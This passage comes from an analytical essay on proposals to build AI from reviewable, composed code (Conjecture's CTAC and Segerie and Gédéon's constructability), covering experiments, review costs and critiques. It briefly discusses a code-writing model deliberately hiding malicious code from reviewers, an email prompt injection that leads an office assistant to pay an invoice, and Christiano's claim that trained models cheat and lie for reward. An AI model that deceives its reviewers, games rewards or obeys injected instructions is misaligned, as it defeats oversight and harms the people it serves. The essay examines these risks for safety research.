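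| 4. Vertical scaling | teach a model harder skills and check what it learned from each lesson | internal research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | write programs that reason as people do, for large real problems | some internal work |

CTAC stands for "Cognitive TACtics". A program can be a single line:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

The program stores the language model's answer as `selected_animal` for later lines to use. Because the request is small, a programmer can run it a hundred times and count how often the answer is a fluffy mammal. The line itself doesn't prevent the model from returning "duckling", so the programmer has to add a check, as in the language-model programs already described.

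Leahy and Alfour wanted their own language because they planned commands that are awkward to add to existing languages. They took inspiration from Ltac, a language for writing proofs in Coq, which is a proof assistant similar to Lean. Ltac's `try` command runs a proof step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. To do the same in most languages, a programmer would need access to the state of the whole program. For CTAC, they imagined commands that would prompt a model to comment on the program's recent steps, turn a successful series of steps into a reusable program, or pause until a person has looked at something suspicious. They also considered tracking uncertainty throughout a program, which would help with the smudged receipt if the model's reported doubts were reliable.

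### Adding abilities without losing track of them

The third phase took Voyager as its example. In Voyager, GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, called skills, and never controls the game directly. New skills can call older ones, so the system learns by adding code. Leahy and Alfour liked this because people can read a skill before it runs, watch it while it runs and study the record afterwards.

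But they also looked through the skills from one of Voyager's runs. Some were sensible, such as `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`, but others were too specific, such as `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. A programmer would have written one skill for catching fish, with the number as an input. A library of near-duplicates soon becomes hard to follow, because correcting one version leaves the others unchanged. They called this the key problem of the third phase, and named type systems, better debuggers and measures of complexity as tools for solving it.

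Some abilities, such as writing in a particular style, don't suit short programs. For these, Conjecture proposed a fourth phase in which developers would teach a model one thing at a time, check what it had learned from each lesson and undo any lesson that went wrong. The most ambitious version would start from an "empty language model", trained on patterns of language and reasoning but on no facts, so that developers would know where each fact it later learned came from. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one and instead studied how existing models generalise from further training. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on this, but no results that others could check.

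In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The closure is weak evidence about the idea, since companies close for many reasons. But Conjecture closed without demonstrating the harder phases. The roadmap contains no experiment on whether CTAC programs are more predictable than other language-model programs, or whether they stay readable as they grow.

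### Training by pull request

Constructability keeps the trial and error of ordinary training but changes what happens after an error. Instead of adjusting millions of weights, a language model proposes a change to the program's code. Programmers call such a proposal a pull request: other people can read it, test it, and accept or reject it. The loop would run roughly as follows:

1. People and language models write a simple first version of the AI.
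2. The program attempts a task, usually in a simulation, and makes a mistake.
3. A language model works out what the program should have done and writes a change to the code.
4. Automatic tests, other models and people check the change.
5. If it passes, it becomes part of the program, and the loop starts again.

In the game of Go, for example, an existing strong program could identify the losing move. One language model would explain the better move, and another would turn the explanation into code.

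Early versions would still use neural networks, but only small ones with narrow jobs. Reviewers would examine the whole program and remove dangerous abilities before anyone used it. The program would then stop learning, unlike Voyager, which writes new skills while it plays. Segerie and Gédéon imagined many limited systems working together, such as a household robot with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. More speculatively, they hoped that language models might one day write a plain-code replacement for themselves.

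The model that writes the code is a weak point, because it must program very well and for now only deep learning produces such models. The plan is therefore to keep the model in the laboratory and release only the code it writes, after review.

### The flower experiment

Segerie and Gédéon tried part of the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The task was to recognise one class, mostly daisies. They described a flower by its parts and trained a small network for each part. One network recognised petals, another the disk in the middle, and a third used these two to recognise a flower head, with 85 per cent accuracy.

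The complete system classified 76 per cent of the pictures correctly, in a test where half the pictures showed the flower. An ordinary network of similar size, trained on the whole task, reached 92 per cent. The composed system made three times as many mistakes (24 per cent against 8). It was a quick prototype, so better engineering might narrow the gap, but the task was also easy by the standards of modern vision systems.

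The researchers hoped a language model would sort the pieces of each picture into petals, disks and so on. The models they tried were too unreliable, so people did the sorting by hand. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that small networks can be combined than that the loop can run mostly by itself.

### Could plain code be good enough?

Their best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that was already far better than any person before it began to use a neural network in 2020. Volunteers proposed changes to its code, and an automatic system tested them. Between versions 1 and 10, the program stayed at about 14,000 lines, while its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale. On that scale, the expected score of the stronger player is

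1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a difference of 780 points, the expected score is about 0.99, so version 10 should take about 99 of every 100 points against version 1. A program can therefore improve a great deal without growing. However, changes to a chess program are easy to test because chess has exact rules and a clear winner. Stockfish also eventually adopted a neural network.

Eureka, a more recent precedent, uses a language model to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. Its functions were short and outperformed those written by human experts. But a reward function only specifies what the robot should learn, while constructability would also require writing the code that controls the robot.

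Segerie and Gédéon also estimated how much work would be available. They put the effort behind Google's code at about 600,000 years of work (30,000 engineers for 20 years), and cited a forecast that copies of a single model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work. To estimate how much code a humanlike system might need, they supposed that a person learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines of code, which they compared with the size of Apple's macOS. The number of concepts is generous, since nobody learns one every minute of the day and night, but nobody has shown that ten lines are enough for a concept such as "dog", which programmers failed to write down for decades.

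They see the central uncertainty as whether general, humanlike ability requires large networks in which everything is connected, or whether more modular code can match it. Sutton argues that general methods overtake hand-built structure. They answer that he calls for computing power and search, and that their method would use plenty of both. This reply is fair as long as machines do most of the building, but people would then have to review what the machines build.

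### How much code people can review

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and works 1,700 hours a year. These figures are only for illustration.

| Program | Lines | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish before 2020 | 14,000 | 70 hours |
| Segerie and Gédéon's estimate for a humanlike system | 100 million | about 294 years |

A thousand reviewers could read the larger program in under four months, which a big company could afford. But reading each line once isn't enough, because parts can affect one another. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could interact, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Good interfaces rule out most of these interactions, but someone has to check that they do.

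Segerie and Gédéon suggest matching the testing of SQLite, a widely used database with about 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, the larger program in the table would need 59 billion lines of tests. Language models would have to write them, and a model's mistake about what the program should do can carry over into its tests.

Language model output is already straining human reviewers in mathematics, as with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Lean can check formalised proofs, but most programs have no exact specification to check against. Debugging is also slow, even for experts who can read every message in a failed multi-agent run.

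### Readable lines in an unreadable program

The most obvious objection is that a person may understand every line of a program without understanding the program. Leahy and Alfour give a good example themselves, from a former employee's account of Oracle's database. The code runs to millions of lines, with thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. Although it is all ordinary code, nobody at the company can predict what a change will do, so a programmer who changes one line has to wait days for millions of tests to run and then work through the ones that failed.

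They reply that Oracle's problem is bad engineering, and that good engineering keeps complexity under control. Programmers can restrict the kinds of code they allow, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, does for the language C. Its rules require every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that an automatic tool can confirm (apart from one loop per task that waits for requests), and they forbid functions from calling themselves. Tools can establish much more about programs that follow such rules, although no tool can find every fault in every possible program. The rules also make some programs harder to write, and Segerie and Gédéon's prototype gives little idea of what a general AI would look like under them.

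Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than complexity. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, often through an apparent mistake. To rule out such tricks, a reviewer would have to rule out nearly all bugs. Segerie and Gédéon would have both models and people review the code, but a reviewing model that is a copy of the one that wrote the code may miss the same problems. For now, they assume that the model writing the code does not engage in deep deception, and argue that people overestimate this danger. The safety case depends heavily on that assumption, since the reason for confining the model is that nobody can guarantee it is safe.

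### What the labels mean

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, attacks the idea of readable symbols more directly in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small network of causes. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on the sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. A program represents this as a product of probabilities:

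P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". The five names make the formula easier to read but have no effect on the calculation. The program would calculate the same numbers if the names were random strings, or if they were "season", "room temperature", "exercise", "sleep quality" and "productivity", which could depend on each other in the same pattern.

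To Wentworth, interpreting a system means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. In a neural network, researchers might look for a unit that reliably responds to trees. In a symbolic program, they would have to ignore the name "tree" on a variable and establish whether the variable corresponds to trees. He argues that this is the same problem, and that nobody is better at solving it for symbolic programs than for neural networks. An unlabelled network at least doesn't give people the false sense of understanding that variable names can.

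The evidence supports him on the central point. DeepProbLog added correctly while misreading nearly every digit, though its program called them digits.

A reviewer whose comments were published with the essay agrees with this point but finds the title too strong, because a model's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled quantities is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, both are hopeless. Today's symbolic models tend to be small and written by people, but one that could match an advanced AI might have billions of parts that a machine inferred from data.

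A program also contains more than names. If a variable called `temperature` gets its value from a thermometer, an engineer can follow the code back to the thermometer and test it. The expense limit of 75 has a meaning because someone in the firm chose it. These replies work best for the parts that people wrote or can trace to a known source. In the flower experiment, "petal" meant petal because people had sorted the training pictures by hand, the step the researchers had hoped to automate. When a language model both writes a component and names it, someone has to test whether the name describes what the component does.

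### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose an office assistant has one component that summarises incoming emails, another that adds tasks to a list and a third that carries out the tasks. A stranger emails the firm, "Please pay the attached invoice today." The first component summarises the message, the second lists the payment as a task and the third pays the invoice. Reviewing the components one by one would not have revealed the problem, because each works as intended.

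Both proposals do more than check the parts. Segerie and Gédéon would test the whole system in a simulation before releasing it, for instance by using a video-generating model to predict what happens when the robot moves its arm. They think a complete simulation in plain code would be too hard to write, so the safety test for the readable program would depend on an unreadable network. Reviewers would also have to think of the dangerous situations, including the stranger's email, before they could test them.

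Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that a version of Voyager that could use a whole computer instead of a game would, by default, have no limit on what it might learn to do. They argue that people could set limits because its skills would be ordinary programs, but they don't explain how to calculate what thousands of skills can do in combination.

Another argument for cognitive emulation is that humanlike parts should fail in familiar, human ways. This is plausible for a single emulation running at human speed. But much of the safety of human institutions comes from how slowly people work and how few of them there are. A clerk who misreads a rule may make a few dozen mistakes before a colleague notices, while a thousand copies of a program could make the same mistake thousands of times in an afternoon. The company's test of replacing people with emulations would therefore have to cover speed and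 numbers as well as reasoning.

Both proposals leave the problem of misuse for others to solve. A malicious owner can tell a well-understood system to do harm, and someone who steals readable code can easily modify it.

### Developers who don't accept the limits

Even if composition worked, a company that trained ever larger networks might build powerful AI first. Conjecture admitted in 2023 that its path was slower. It compared Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work to build, with the later AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and was simpler in some ways and much stronger.

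One reply is that being able to understand a system makes up for lost capability. Engineers can repair and extend a program they understand, and a firm may prefer a predictable system to a slightly more capable one. This should hold for software that handles expense claims, and probably for much other business software. It is less persuasive for a company racing to build the most powerful AI, which may also have to give up more capability.

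The proposals therefore depend on political limits on AI development, because without them a safer way to build AI protects only the people whose suppliers choose to use it. Segerie and Gédéon want an international agreement that keeps powerful trained models inside laboratories, though they say the world does not seem to be heading that way. They argue that such an agreement is necessary whether or not anyone pursues constructability. Leahy and Alfour likewise assume that governments prevent a direct race to superintelligence.

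### Training first and studying afterwards

The main alternative is to train one large model for whatever it can do, then study its internals and correct what is wrong. This approach gives up no capability at the start, and it applies to models people already use. Segerie and Gédéon are pessimistic about it, and Leahy and Alfour consider it hopeless to reverse-engineer everything a trained model has learned.

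Researchers can find some of what a model has learned, though. In 2026, Guide Labs found concepts that its model Steerling had learned by itself. The company had designed Steerling to make such concepts easier to find, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. A list of concepts also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. To use the list for safety, a developer would need to know that no important concept is missing and that changing one has the intended effect.

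In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) is also pessimistic about correcting trained models. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes only makes it cleverer. He thinks developers can't yet rely on any of the available remedies and should probably slow down now. His argument is a reason to look for other ways of building AI, but it doesn't show that composition would succeed where those remedies fail.

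The two routes also depend on each other. A CTAC program calls a trained language model, and constructability needs one to write its code, so both proposals would benefit from better ways to examine such models. Constructability could also directly use what researchers find inside them. Segerie and Gédéon point to a study in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If people can learn a concept from a network, a programmer may be able to write it as code, although nobody in that study had to do so.
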